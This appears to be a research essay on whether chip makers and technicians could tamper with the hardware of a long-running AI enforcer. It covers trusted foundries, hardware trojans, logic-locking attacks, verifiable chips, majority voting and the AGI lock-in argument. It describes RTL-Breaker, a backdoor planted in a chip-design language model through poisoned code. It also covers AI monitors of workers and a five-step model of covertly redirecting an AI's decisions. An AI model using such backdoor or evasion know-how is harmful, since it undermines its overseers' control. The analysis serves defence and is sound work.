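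NVIDIA says the agent only reads data and can't change how a GPU works, and Antipov reports that it can't switch one off. Customers can check this in the agent's public code, but they can't as easily check the GPU's firmware, which NVIDIA also controls.

NVIDIA can enforce the requirement without a kill switch because cloud companies want to buy more chips. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push* (2026), an executive at a server company with a Malaysian office said the company would adopt the software if that helped customers get approval. In about a year, NVIDIA turned an optional maintenance tool into a condition of doing business, without altering any chips. An AI enforcer that needed new accelerators every few years would give its supplier similar leverage.

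### Flaws, vendor powers and secret backdoors

People often call all of these things backdoors, but the evidence for each is different:

| | Example | Evidence that it exists | Why the owner needs the vendor's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | AMT accepts an empty response | Researchers can reproduce it | Only the vendor can sign a fix |
| Documented vendor power | Intel and AMD decide which firmware runs | Manuals, or the vendor's own statements | The vendor can sign firmware that behaves differently |
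| Secret backdoor | Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines | Internal documents, or hidden code traced to the maker | In signed firmware, only the vendor can sign a clean replacement |

An owner who refuses updates avoids unwelcome changes but keeps every flaw in the old version. Disabling an unneeded feature such as AMT is a good precaution, though the owner still relies on the vendor's firmware to apply the setting. If a backdoor is in the silicon, as in the ProASIC3, a signed firmware update may not remove it.

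Vendors can also lose control of their keys. In 2023, criminals stole data from the computer maker MSI and published it. The security company Binarly found that the data included firmware signing keys and, for more than 100 products, keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking a computer's startup code. Anyone with those keys could sign malicious startup code that the affected machines would accept. MSI could issue new firmware, but it couldn't replace the Boot Guard key fingerprints already burned into the hardware.

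A regime that didn't want to depend on a foreign vendor could commission its own processors and keep control of the signing key. The official with access to that key could then change the firmware on every machine running the AI enforcer, and each machine would accept the change as genuine.

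## The record of the US Trusted Foundry Program

To have its chips made by people it trusted, the US government chose to pay a company to run a factory under government rules rather than build its own. In 2003, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communication systems, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program the following year.

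Chip production was moving to Asia, where adversaries might find it easier to tamper with chips or steal designs. The military also orders small batches of unusual chips and needs them for decades, so commercial foundries had little reason to want its business. Mak (2015) testified to Congress for GAO, in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, that IBM was the only US-based company able to supply leading-edge chips under the program's conditions. GAO counted chips with features of 90 nanometers or smaller as leading-edge, which was a loose definition by 2015.

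### Ten years, one year at a time

IBM made the chips in East Fishkill, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. Its first ten-year contract was initially worth more than $600 million, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *DOD, NSA Enter A New World Order*. The second was supposed to run from 2014 to 2023 through one-year renewals that either side could decline.

This arrangement baffled members of Congress at an October 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015). Kristen Baldwin, a Defense Department official, explained that IBM had been the only bidder and would not commit to more. Her colleague Andre Gudger said IBM was losing about $750 million a year on the business.

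The department told the committee that it paid contractors about $65 million a year for trusted services. A chip could cost less than $290 or more than $3,300, depending on the kind of production run. The department said a commercial customer ordering equally few chips would pay about the same, so the high prices seem to be due more to small orders than to security.

### What accreditation requires

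In 2006, the program began adding suppliers of older kinds of chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits them. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, a supplier must keep a chain of custody for every chip, guard against interruptions in supply, prevent tampering, and protect the chips from reverse engineering.

The supplier needs security clearances for its site and staff, a written custody plan, and a system that tracks changes to designs and processes, according to slides from NDIA (2024), a defense industry association. DMEA audits the procedures, and a separate security agency inspects the site.

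DMEA accredits companies for particular stages: design, mask making, fabrication, packaging, testing and brokering. In October 2015, the program had 72 suppliers, 22 of which were foundries. A customer who wants protection at every stage must therefore check that each company is accredited for the work it will do.

The rule that requires accredited suppliers applies only to chips designed or adapted for a specific military use. It doesn't cover off-the-shelf chips, which make up most of the chips in critical defense systems, according to a participant in a 2016 National Academies workshop. A panel of 27 experts led by the Air Force's chief scientist later found that the "vast majority" of the Defense Department's chip purchases bypassed accredited suppliers, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). For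 chips the rule doesn't cover, the department relies more on other measures, such as its rules against counterfeits.

### IBM leaves the business

In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them. A member of Congress said the trade press had been discussing a possible sale for about three years. But Mak found that the Defense Department had no near-term alternative when the transfer went through in July 2015.

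A survey found that 139 government programs used the plants and that 120 of those programs needed trusted services. Gudger testified that losing access would cost the department more than $1 billion, but in later written answers the department put the effect in the hundreds of millions.

The department kept its supply of chips by moving the contract to a new US subsidiary of GlobalFoundries, giving the plants interim accreditation, and adding restrictions on visitors, exports and joint business. An IBM unit that was not part of the sale continued to oversee security. The department also asked the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs US spy satellites) and its own acquisition executives to budget for "lifetime buys", in which a customer orders, before production ends, all the chips it expects to need.

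Accreditation gave the government a way to vet workers in the plants, but IBM still left chip manufacturing. The Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that GlobalFoundries might leave too, because the program's contract brought in less than 2% of its revenue and came up for renewal every year. The institute recommended that a commercial foundry make the transistors and a government plant add the wiring.

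GlobalFoundries stayed, and in 2023 it won a third ten-year contract, worth up to $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. But it sold the East Fishkill plant to onsemi, which took over in early 2023 as the plant's third owner in eight years. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* now lists Burlington and Malta, New York, as its accredited plants. Cypress, which was on the Trusted Foundry Program's supplier list in October 2016, sold its Minnesota plant the following year, and it became the foundry SkyWater.

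If plants changed hands even once every twenty years, an AI enforcer that depended on one plant for sixty years would have to decide about three times whether to trust a new owner.

### Trusted but out of date

*U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the program's only advanced foundry could not then make chips below 32 nanometers. Commercial foundries were already making 10-nanometer chips. In 2020, Mark Lewis, a senior Pentagon research official, said some trusted chips were two generations behind, according to MilitarySpot. He blamed the Pentagon's small orders, which gave trusted suppliers too little reason to invest.

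DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process in March 2023. Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit a more advanced process. NVIDIA's best AI accelerators then used a process labeled 4 nanometers, so a buyer who insisted on accredited production would have needed more chips and more electricity for the same work.

### Zero trust

Lisa Porter, then the Defense Department's deputy research chief, called the trusted-foundry model outdated in *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (2019). She wanted a "zero trust" approach, in which the department would rely on evidence about the product instead of trusting the supplier.

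Porter gave another reason in *Witness Statement* (2021). She said Edward Snowden had shown that a secure perimeter offers little protection from someone already inside. Lewis had made the same point about people "behind the guards, who we think we've cleared".

The department's main attempt to put this into practice was microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Modern foundries already record a lot of data to find manufacturing faults, and inspectors can search the same records for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay might mean that someone took a batch aside, and unusual process settings might show that the foundry processed that batch differently. Inspectors can also check whether the foundry made more chips than the customer ordered. The department tried the approach on a chip for military GPS receivers.

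Manufacturing records may show every wafer being processed normally even if someone swapped a few look-alike cells in the layout file before the foundry made its masks, as in the attack by Dorschel and colleagues. The method is therefore also supposed to include checks on the design. It still depends on foundries sharing their data, which a dishonest foundry could falsify first.

Coleman's panel thought the method was promising but underfunded and still at the prototype stage. The panel also called "quantifiable" a misnomer, because assurance cannot be measured as a number. In 2022, a congressional committee had complained that the department would not plan a transition until someone proved that the new method protected chips at least as well as the old one. The committee rightly considered this demand nearly impossible to meet, since nobody had measured how well the old method protected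 them.

### Three levels of assurance

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out a way to decide how much checking a custom or reconfigurable chip needs. A program first considers what would happen if the whole system failed or an adversary took control of it. The answer determines which attacks it has to guard against:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of failure | Essential military capabilities remain | Essential capabilities may suffer, but backups exist | Possible threat to the government's existence |
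| Access the attacker needs | One available point | One difficult point, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Already public | Low risk to put into practice | Technically feasible |
| Investment | Minimal | A large team from several fields | A national priority |

Level 3 includes the attacks in levels 1 and 2. It can also include "blind" attacks, whose results the attacker can't aim or control precisely.

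The program may then assign a lower level to a less important component, but not lower than the level of any component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. The NSA gives the example of a simple part that distributes power, which could do catastrophic harm if an adversary subverted it. Under this rule, an AI server's management controller would need the same level as the accelerators if it could change their firmware.

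The Department of Defense's current policy, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), directs its agencies to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when they are available. It also permits "evidence-based assurance", which considers test results, the chip's security features and whether the supplier is accredited, or another risk-based method that the agency head approves.

On August 25, 2026, the NSA published its first guidance specifically for custom chips with fixed circuits (ASICs). One report describes 18 categories of threats, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, and the other recommends defenses for level 1. Rambus, which sells security circuits to chip companies, explains the second report in an article also carried by the trade site Design & Reuse. Programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a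 waiver. If any part of the work is done elsewhere, the NSA recommends additional checks.

According to Rambus, the level 1 report mainly covers single-die packages and excludes firmware. Most large AI accelerators combine logic dies with stacks of memory, so they fall outside its main scope.

The 2022 report anticipated guides at all three levels for custom chips and for off-the-shelf parts, but some are still missing. NSA's list of its publications, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes no level 2 or 3 guide for fixed custom chips and no guide at any level for off-the-shelf parts, the kind the department buys most.

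### Paying Intel for advanced production

In 2015, Intel and Samsung had advanced foundries in the United States, but neither was in the trusted supplier program. The Defense Department has since tried to use commercial plants like these without taking them over. Through RAMP-C, which began in 2021, it paid a group led by Intel to develop test chips for the military on an advanced commercial process. In September 2024, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to expand production of leading-edge chips for the government.

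In August 2025, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, partly with Secure Enclave money. The stake gives the government a financial interest in keeping its supplier in business, which it never had with IBM, but no seat on Intel's board. Even with the stake and the award, inspectors would have to check the designs and a sample of the finished chips for trojans.

### No public trojan

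Neither Mak's testimony nor the 2015 hearing mentions a trojan in a chip from an accredited supplier. This is weak evidence that there were none, partly because the government might keep such a discovery secret. Mak's fuller report is restricted, and Brett Hamilton, the Navy's chief engineer for trusted microelectronics, told the committee that government laboratories had experience protecting sensitive information about threats they found.

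It also matters how many chips anyone examined closely. If inspectors open *n* chips at random, always recognize a trojan and find none, they can be 95% confident that the share of altered chips is below roughly

3 / n.

Opening 300 chips and finding them all clean would therefore put the share of tampered chips below about 1%. Neither Mak nor the witnesses said how many chips were opened. Hamilton said laboratories could examine chips in depth only "on a limited basis".

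The lack of reported trojans in chips from accredited plants also does not show that these plants are safer than others, because none of the confirmed tampering cases described earlier involved a trojan fabricated into an ordinary commercial chip either.

The remaining danger is someone with a clearance. Suppose 500 people at a plant could each help insert a trojan, and the chance that any one of them is working for an adversary is only one in a thousand. The chance that at least one is would be

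1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The real numbers are unknown. A single traitor would still have to get past access controls and checks by colleagues, but someone cleared to handle a secret design may already know what the chip is for and which circuits matter.

### Trusted sites and verification

Coleman's panel concluded that the trusted foundry mainly protects secrets and doesn't by itself add assurance that a chip works as intended, but DMEA says its suppliers prevent tampering. The panel seems more accurate about deliberate tampering by staff, since it found the loyalty of cleared workers reasonable to assume but "impossible to prove".

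But secrecy also helps prevent tampering. Hamilton explained that someone who knew little about a chip could still make it fail at random, but would need detailed knowledge of the design to add a hidden kill switch. Keeping designs from outsiders therefore makes targeted trojans harder to build, though it doesn't stop people who already have access.

The panel also rated mask and wafer production as the least vulnerable stage for advanced chips. It considered design, design checks, packaging, testing and configuration riskier, but found that past efforts had concentrated on the factory. DMEA accredits companies for several of those riskier stages, which is why the Potomac Institute calls the program's name a misnomer. Even so, the panel's ranking is a good reason to spend more of any additional funding on checking designs.

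Hamilton told the committee that the department "can't really test our way out of this problem". The largest commercial chip he knew of had 20 billion transistors, and a kill switch might need 1,000 of them, or one in every 20 million. Laboratories could examine only a small fraction of the chips the military used.

The panel recommended combining the two approaches for the most sensitive chips. Older plants without automation produce too little data for the new checks to add much, so the department has to rely more on their staff. Advanced plants already collect the data, and clearing all their workers would be expensive for little extra security.

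Hamilton's laboratories also wanted the government to "acquire to verify" by requiring suppliers to deliver the design files along with the chips. This would make independent checks faster and cheaper, and give inspectors a layout to compare with the silicon, as Puschner and colleagues had when they searched for altered cells.

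## Designs that tolerate untrusted chips

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a programmer can alter a tool so that it adds a hidden flaw to whatever it builds, including the next version of itself. His example was a compiler, which translates the source code people write into a program a computer can run. He first changed the compiler so that it added a password he knew whenever it compiled Unix's login program. He then made it recognize its own source code and add both changes to any new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source, and anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong.

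*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. Thompson also corrupted the disassembler, which the group could have used to examine the finished program.

### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler's answer was to bring in a second compiler that someone else had written. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code *s* and the second compiler T, and write c(*s*, X) for the program that compiler X produces from *s*. If A is supposed to have compiled itself, the tester checks whether

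c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

The inner step produces a new compiler whose bytes differ from A's, because T translates code in its own way. But both compilers should behave as *s* specifies, so when the new one translates *s* again, the result should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's hidden code, the result won't match unless T adds the same code. T can have flaws, as long as they don't affect this test.

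Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise says that inspectors have to check both that a chip matches its design and that the design has no backdoor.

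Thompson's argument applies directly to chip-design software, such as the corrupted synthesis tools that Hashmat and colleagues studied. It may also apply to language models that write chip designs. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called RTL-Breaker, in which someone plants examples in public design code. A model trained on that code then writes a trojan when a rare keyword appears in a request. One defense reduced the attack's success rate to 33%, and another brought it close to zero.

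A chip that corrupts its own successors is harder to build. It would have to detect, from low-level operations, that the computer was designing another chip, and then change that design in a useful way. Wheeler considers this attack far less likely than the software version.

His own method is also much weaker when applied to chips. Chips, unlike copies of a program, are never identical, so inspectors need some way to decide which differences matter. They may also lack a complete reference, because foundries adjust layouts in ways they don't disclose to designers.

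Other designs avoid comparing the chips' structure. They limit what an untrusted factory can learn, or make the system safe even if some chips misbehave:

| Approach | What it protects | Who or what must be honest | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split fabrication | Part of the wiring plan | The second foundry | Finding two compatible foundries |
| Logic locking | Part of the chip's function | The designer and whoever loads the key | Extra gates and secure key storage |
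| Verifiable ASICs | The correctness of results | The slower chip that checks them | A great deal of extra computation |
| Multi-vendor security module | Secret keys | At least one chip in each group | Several chips for each job |

### Splitting the chip between two foundries

A foundry makes a chip's transistors first, then adds layers of wiring above them. In split fabrication, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted foundry adds the remaining wiring. The untrusted foundry can see the gates but not all of their connections, so it has trouble finding the few gates that decide, for example, a program's privileges. Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, report that test chips made this way had almost no faults and ran about 5% slower.

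Layout software makes the missing wires easier to guess because it places connected cells close together. Researchers in some of the surveyed studies claim to have reconstructed nearly all the hidden connections, while others had little success. *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Li, Knechtel and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that was 1.21 times as accurate as an earlier attack when the first foundry made only the lowest layer of wires. An attacker who obtains the netlist from someone at the design company doesn't need to guess the connections.

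Designers can hide more by splitting the chip at a lower layer, but then the trusted foundry has to make finer wires that line up with the other foundry's layers. Memory blocks often use four or five layers of wiring, so designers may also have to redesign them to fit a lower split.

Another approach is to hide the data. *Propelling Innovation to Defeat Data-Leakage Hardware Trojans* (2024) proposes that a trusted foundry make a small part of the chip that generates random bits and mixes them into the computation. The untrusted part has no access to those bits, so a trojan there can't leak the original data. The method doesn't ensure that the chip's results are correct.

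Splitting is easier in products that already combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, on a shared silicon base. (Engineers also call this base an interposer, but it is a normal part of the product, unlike those that attackers put in memory slots.) Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *2.5D Root of Trust* that a trusted plant make the base with an older process and build monitoring circuits into it. All traffic between chiplets passes through the base, which can block a chiplet's requests for memory it has no right to use. On a 64-core processor design, the checks reduced performance by about 4% on average.

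These checks still work if an attacker knows the wiring, which is useful because Wang, Wu and Gupta, in *Reverse Engineering for 2.5D Split Manufactured ICs*, reconstructed all the hidden wires between modules in designs split this way. The base checks where data goes but not whether a calculation is correct, so an accelerator chiplet that is allowed to read a model's weights could still replace some of them internally and return a wrong answer. Knechtel and colleagues call the security of AI accelerators built from several vendors' chiplets a critical gap that researchers have not yet addressed.

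### Logic locking and the search for its keys

In logic locking, the designer adds gates that make the chip work properly only with a secret key. The simplest kind is an exclusive-or gate on an existing wire, with one bit of the key as its other input. If that bit is wrong, the gate inverts the signal. The designer loads the key after the chips come back from the foundry, so the foundry never needs to know it. *Integrity at Every Link*, by Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, reports that Hensoldt Cyber has produced a fully locked commercial processor, the MiG-V.

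The best-known attack requires the locked netlist and a working chip, which an attacker may be able to buy. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) describes the attack, in which a program called a SAT solver looks for an input on which two possible keys give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip, rules out every key that would give a different output from the chip's, and repeats the process.

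For example, take a circuit that should compute *a* · *b*, locked with two key bits:

y = ((a ⊕ k₁) · b) ⊕ k₂

The correct key is 00. When *a* and *b* are both 0, the output equals k₂, but the working chip outputs 0, which rules out the two keys with k₂ = 1. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the two remaining keys give different outputs, so one more test identifies the right one. A real key is much longer, but each test can rule out a very large number of keys. The attack broke almost all the early locking schemes, according to *Cute-Lock* (2025).

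Designers responded with locks in which each wrong key causes an error on only one input. Each test then rules out about one key, so a 64-bit key is about as hard to find as the 64-bit triggers described earlier. But a wrong key works almost perfectly. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) describes an attack called AppSAT that exploits this by stopping once it finds a key with a low enough error rate.

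Newer schemes have had problems too. SCONE, published in 2025, adds *m* inputs to a circuit that has *n*, supposedly increasing the number of possible inputs from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. But Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* that the original inputs determine the added ones. With three original inputs and two added ones, only 8 of the 32 combinations can occur. In the version that builds the encoding into the chip, they recovered the encoding rule in every test, but not the key. They propose a different encoding that withstood the attacks they tried.

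*Knowledge Is Power* (Akib, Liu and Srivastava, 2025) presents an attack that doesn't require a working chip to test, so a foundry could use it even on the first batch.

Reimann and colleagues argue that researchers pay too much attention to how hard the key is to recover and too little to how much harder a locked design is to understand. A foundry could also add a trojan that sends the key to one of the chip's outputs after the owner loads it, and it wouldn't need to understand the rest of the circuit to do so. Reimann and colleagues' ideal alternative is a universal circuit, which looks the same to the foundry whatever the owner later programs it to do. A foundry could still damage such a chip at random but would struggle to target a particular function. The overhead is far too high for ordinary use.

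### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, A and B, and returns C. A trusted chip can pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

A(Br) = Cr.

The check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while calculating C the usual way takes *n*³. For *n* = 10,000, the check needs over 3,000 times fewer. The accelerator has no access to *r* in advance, so it can't tailor a wrong answer to pass. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in the 1970s.

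*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to longer calculations. An advanced, untrusted chip does the calculation and proves the result correct, and a slower chip from a trusted foundry checks the proof. The design represents the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip sends random challenges, which reduce a claim about the final layer to a claim about the layer before it. This repeats until the claim is about the inputs, which the trusted chip can check itself.

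With *d* layers of *G* operations, |*y*| outputs and arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, the chance of accepting a wrong result is less than

(⌈log₂|y|⌉ + 5d log₂G) / p.

For a computation with 20 layers of 1,024 operations each, 1,024 outputs and arithmetic modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance that the trusted chip accepts a wrong result is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. This limit holds regardless of how the foundry altered the untrusted chip or how much computing power that chip has. The untrusted chip can still stop producing results, and the trusted chip must be isolated well enough to prevent interference from it.

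In earlier software systems, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Wahby and colleagues reasoned that a modern chip might be so much better than a trusted one that it could make up for this extra work. They give the example of India, whose 800-nanometer technology was about 10⁸ times worse than the best available, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

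Their system, Zebra, beat running the whole calculation on trusted technology only if that technology was more than a decade behind the untrusted chip's and the calculation consisted of tens of thousands of suitable operations. It was two to three times better on some large mathematical transforms. Even then, the operator needed regular deliveries of hard drives containing data that a trusted machine had calculated in advance. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) counted that preparation, which the earlier comparison had left out.

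AI models seem like good candidates for such checks because they spend much of their time multiplying tables of numbers. But accelerators round their results, so even an untampered chip's answer may fail an exact check. The models also use operations such as comparisons, which take a very large number of additions and multiplications to express.

### Dividing a key among vendors

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, took a different approach for security modules, the devices that banks and other organizations use to store secret keys. Their device, Myst, has 120 smart-card chips that work in small groups. Each chip in a group of three generates its own share of a private key:

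x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

No chip ever holds the whole private key *x*. To decrypt a message or sign a document, each chip does part of the calculation with its own share of the key. When the chips create a key, each first commits to its public contribution by sending a hash of it. Otherwise, a corrupt chip could wait to see the others' contributions and choose its own to control the total.

In Myst, an attacker who has compromised two of the three chips in a group still can't work out the key. With 40 groups, Myst performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. Dividing the work added less than 1% to the time a single chip would take, though creating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer.

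However, one bad chip can stop its group from working. An operator can instead use five chips and let any three complete a job. The group then keeps working if two fail, but an attacker needs to corrupt only three chips, rather than all five, to learn the key. An attacker who takes over a computer authorized to use Myst can also have Myst sign false documents without learning the key.

A vendor could also compromise an untampered chip later by signing new firmware for it, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that owners of untrusted hardware need a secure way to revoke the designer's signing key.

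### Majority votes

Myst protects secrets, but many systems need correct answers. An operator can run the same calculation on several chips and accept the majority's result, as the Boeing 777's flight computer does with three processors. If a trusted device counts the votes, a system with 2*f* + 1 chips can tolerate *f* faulty ones. That device is an obvious target, but it can be very simple and so easier to inspect.

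Without a trusted counter, the computers have to reach agreement by exchanging messages. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating *f* faulty computers this way takes at least 3*f* + 1 computers in total if the faulty ones can behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to the others. Such faults later became known as Byzantine.

Three computers are too few to tolerate even one compromised computer. Suppose A sends "continue" to B and "stop" to C. When B and C compare messages, C can't determine whether A sent conflicting orders or B is misreporting A's order. With a fourth computer, the three uncompromised ones can compare enough reports to reach the same decision. Unforgeable signatures can reduce the number needed, because C could then show the others A's conflicting orders.

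### Three suppliers and one foundry

Voting works best when the chips are unlikely to fail together. If three suppliers are each compromised with an independent probability of 5%, the chance that at least two are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%.

If all three suppliers have their chips made at one foundry, and the danger is a 5% chance that the foundry is compromised, the chance of a corrupt majority goes back up to 5%. Using a different foundry for only one of the suppliers doesn't help, because the two chips from the shared foundry can still outvote the third:

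| Number of foundries | Two or more chips compromised | All three compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.725% | 0.0125% |
| Two | 5% | 0.25% |
| One | 5% | 5% |

The middle column is the chance that a vote could go wrong, and the last column is the chance that a group of three Myst chips could reveal its key. Adding a second foundry cuts the risk to the key by a factor of 20 but doesn't change the risk to the vote.

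Independent foundries are hard to find for advanced chips. Wahby and colleagues wrote in 2016 that only about four would be able to manufacture at 14 nanometers or below, and considered collusion a real possibility. Smart card chips are easier to source from different factories because several vendors own suitable ones. Even chips from different foundries may share a design tool, a cell library or a purchased circuit block, any of which could carry the same trojan into all of them.

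### When honest AI chips disagree

A vote between accelerators of different designs could defeat some of the attacks described earlier. If a model gives a wrong answer on only one type of GPU, as in the experiments by Möller and colleagues, two other types can outvote it. But different types of GPU also round differently, so a vote that required identical numbers might produce no majority even when all three chips were unaltered.

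The counter could instead compare the words the model writes. A language model chooses each word partly from the words before it, so one different choice can change everything that follows. If two honest chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disagreeing on each word, they would disagree somewhere in a 1,000-word ruling about 9.5% of the time. The operators could keep one disagreement from affecting later words by holding a vote after every word and giving all the chips the winning word before they continued. This would slow the system down because every chip would have to wait for the slowest one.

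Another solution is to make all the chips do the same arithmetic. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so a model that used only integers could give identical results on every vendor's chips. Engineers would have to convert the model, check that its judgments had not changed, and give up some of each vendor's fastest software.

The operators could also accept small differences in the numbers, though they would then accept any tampering that stayed within the permitted range. Such tampering would rarely change the model's answer when one option scored far higher than the others, but it could when "guilty" and "innocent" had almost equal scores.

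## Whether makers and technicians could alter a long-running AI enforcer

Majority votes are also part of the best-known argument that AI could hold a regime to its founding rules for longer than any human government has lasted. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) assumes that developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that an institution run by such systems could then pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. The paper claims that this is feasible, but not that it is likely or desirable.

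### The lock-in argument

Rulers die, supporters rebel and successors want different things, but an AI system doesn't age, and its operators can copy it. An institution could store an AI that had studied its founders' intentions in detail and start it up decades later to ask how the founders would have handled a new problem.

The stored copy has to stay accurate. A computer can keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. A reader asked how much extra storage this would take over a billion years, and Finnveden worked it out for hardware that someone regularly services and replaces. He assumed that each bit has a chance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any day, and that the computer keeps five copies and corrects them daily. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

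10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³².

For a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits), that gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance of any error in a billion years. To protect against accidents such as a dropped drive, Finnveden would keep five of these stores in different places, so the data takes up 25 times its original space. He notes that the scheme needs a functioning civilization to supply electricity and new hardware.

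The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues consider this reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger interference, and conclude that only a global catastrophe or "intelligent action" could destroy a well-prepared institution. Deliberate tampering is a form of intelligent action. If each of the five stores independently has a 0.1% chance of an accident on any day, the chance of losing all five on the same day at some point in 50 years is about 2 in 100 billion. But if one group had a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting all five, the chance over 50 years would be 1 in 20,000, nearly three million times higher.

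Learning may change a running AI's goals, so perfect storage doesn't guarantee that it stays loyal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a well-tested state, testing copies in simulated crises, and having AIs that are less exposed to a problem supervise those working on it. They are less certain about this part of the argument than about storage.

They deal with hostile people by assuming that the institution has overwhelming military and economic power, and that loyal AIs do all its essential work and watch everyone who might threaten it. They remain uncertain mainly about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage if power is centralized. A trojan in a widely used chip could have the same effect.

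### Published replies

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) supports the argument and suggests reloading the original AI to check that later versions still have the same goals. It says digital minds could last indefinitely "given proper maintenance", which leaves open who would maintain them. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competition in roughly a billion years, but this hardly matters for an enforcer meant to last decades.

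When Finnveden and colleagues posted their argument online in October 2022, Wei Dai objected that if all the AIs shared a flaw in their reasoning, a persuasive but mistaken argument could mislead them all. Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AIs review it. AIs running on the same chips would also share any flaw in the chip design, and reviewers running on those chips might not notice it.

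### Five conditions for quiet redirection

To change an enforcer's decisions without anyone noticing, an attacker needs all of the following to be true:

1. Someone outside the enforcer handles its hardware.
2. That person can insert a change.
3. The change gets past inspection.
4. The change steers decisions instead of causing faults.
5. The altered decisions survive comparison with those of other copies.

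The chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. If each were 50%, the chance would be about 3%. But the conditions may not be separate obstacles, since an engineer who designs the chip and also writes its tests could satisfy several at once. Someone who only wants to stop the enforcer doesn't need to steer its decisions or fool the other copies.

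### Access to the hardware

An AI enforcer's parts wear out and need replacing, and many companies in several countries make them. Forethought points out that a single country could set up an AI-enforced constitution at home without dominating the world. Such a country might have to buy its accelerators from a rival, which would then have regular access to the enforcer's hardware before delivery.

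The best argument that outsiders would not have access to the hardware is that AI could eventually do all the manufacturing and repairs. Nothing about making chips seems to require a human in principle. But no chip industry runs this way yet, so a regime founded soon would depend on human suppliers for at least its first few sets of hardware.

Access to the hardware doesn't guarantee an opportunity to tamper with it. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI to watch each person, and estimate that computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching 500 workers at a chip plant around the clock would cost about $44 million a year, which most governments could afford. Such an AI would probably stop a technician from soldering in an unfamiliar part.

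Stopping a design engineer is harder, because editing the design is the engineer's job, so the watcher has to understand the purpose of each edit. A human-level AI should be able to follow a human engineer's work. Finnveden and colleagues warn that it might not understand the work of a more capable AI, which might be designing the chips by then.

### Getting past inspection

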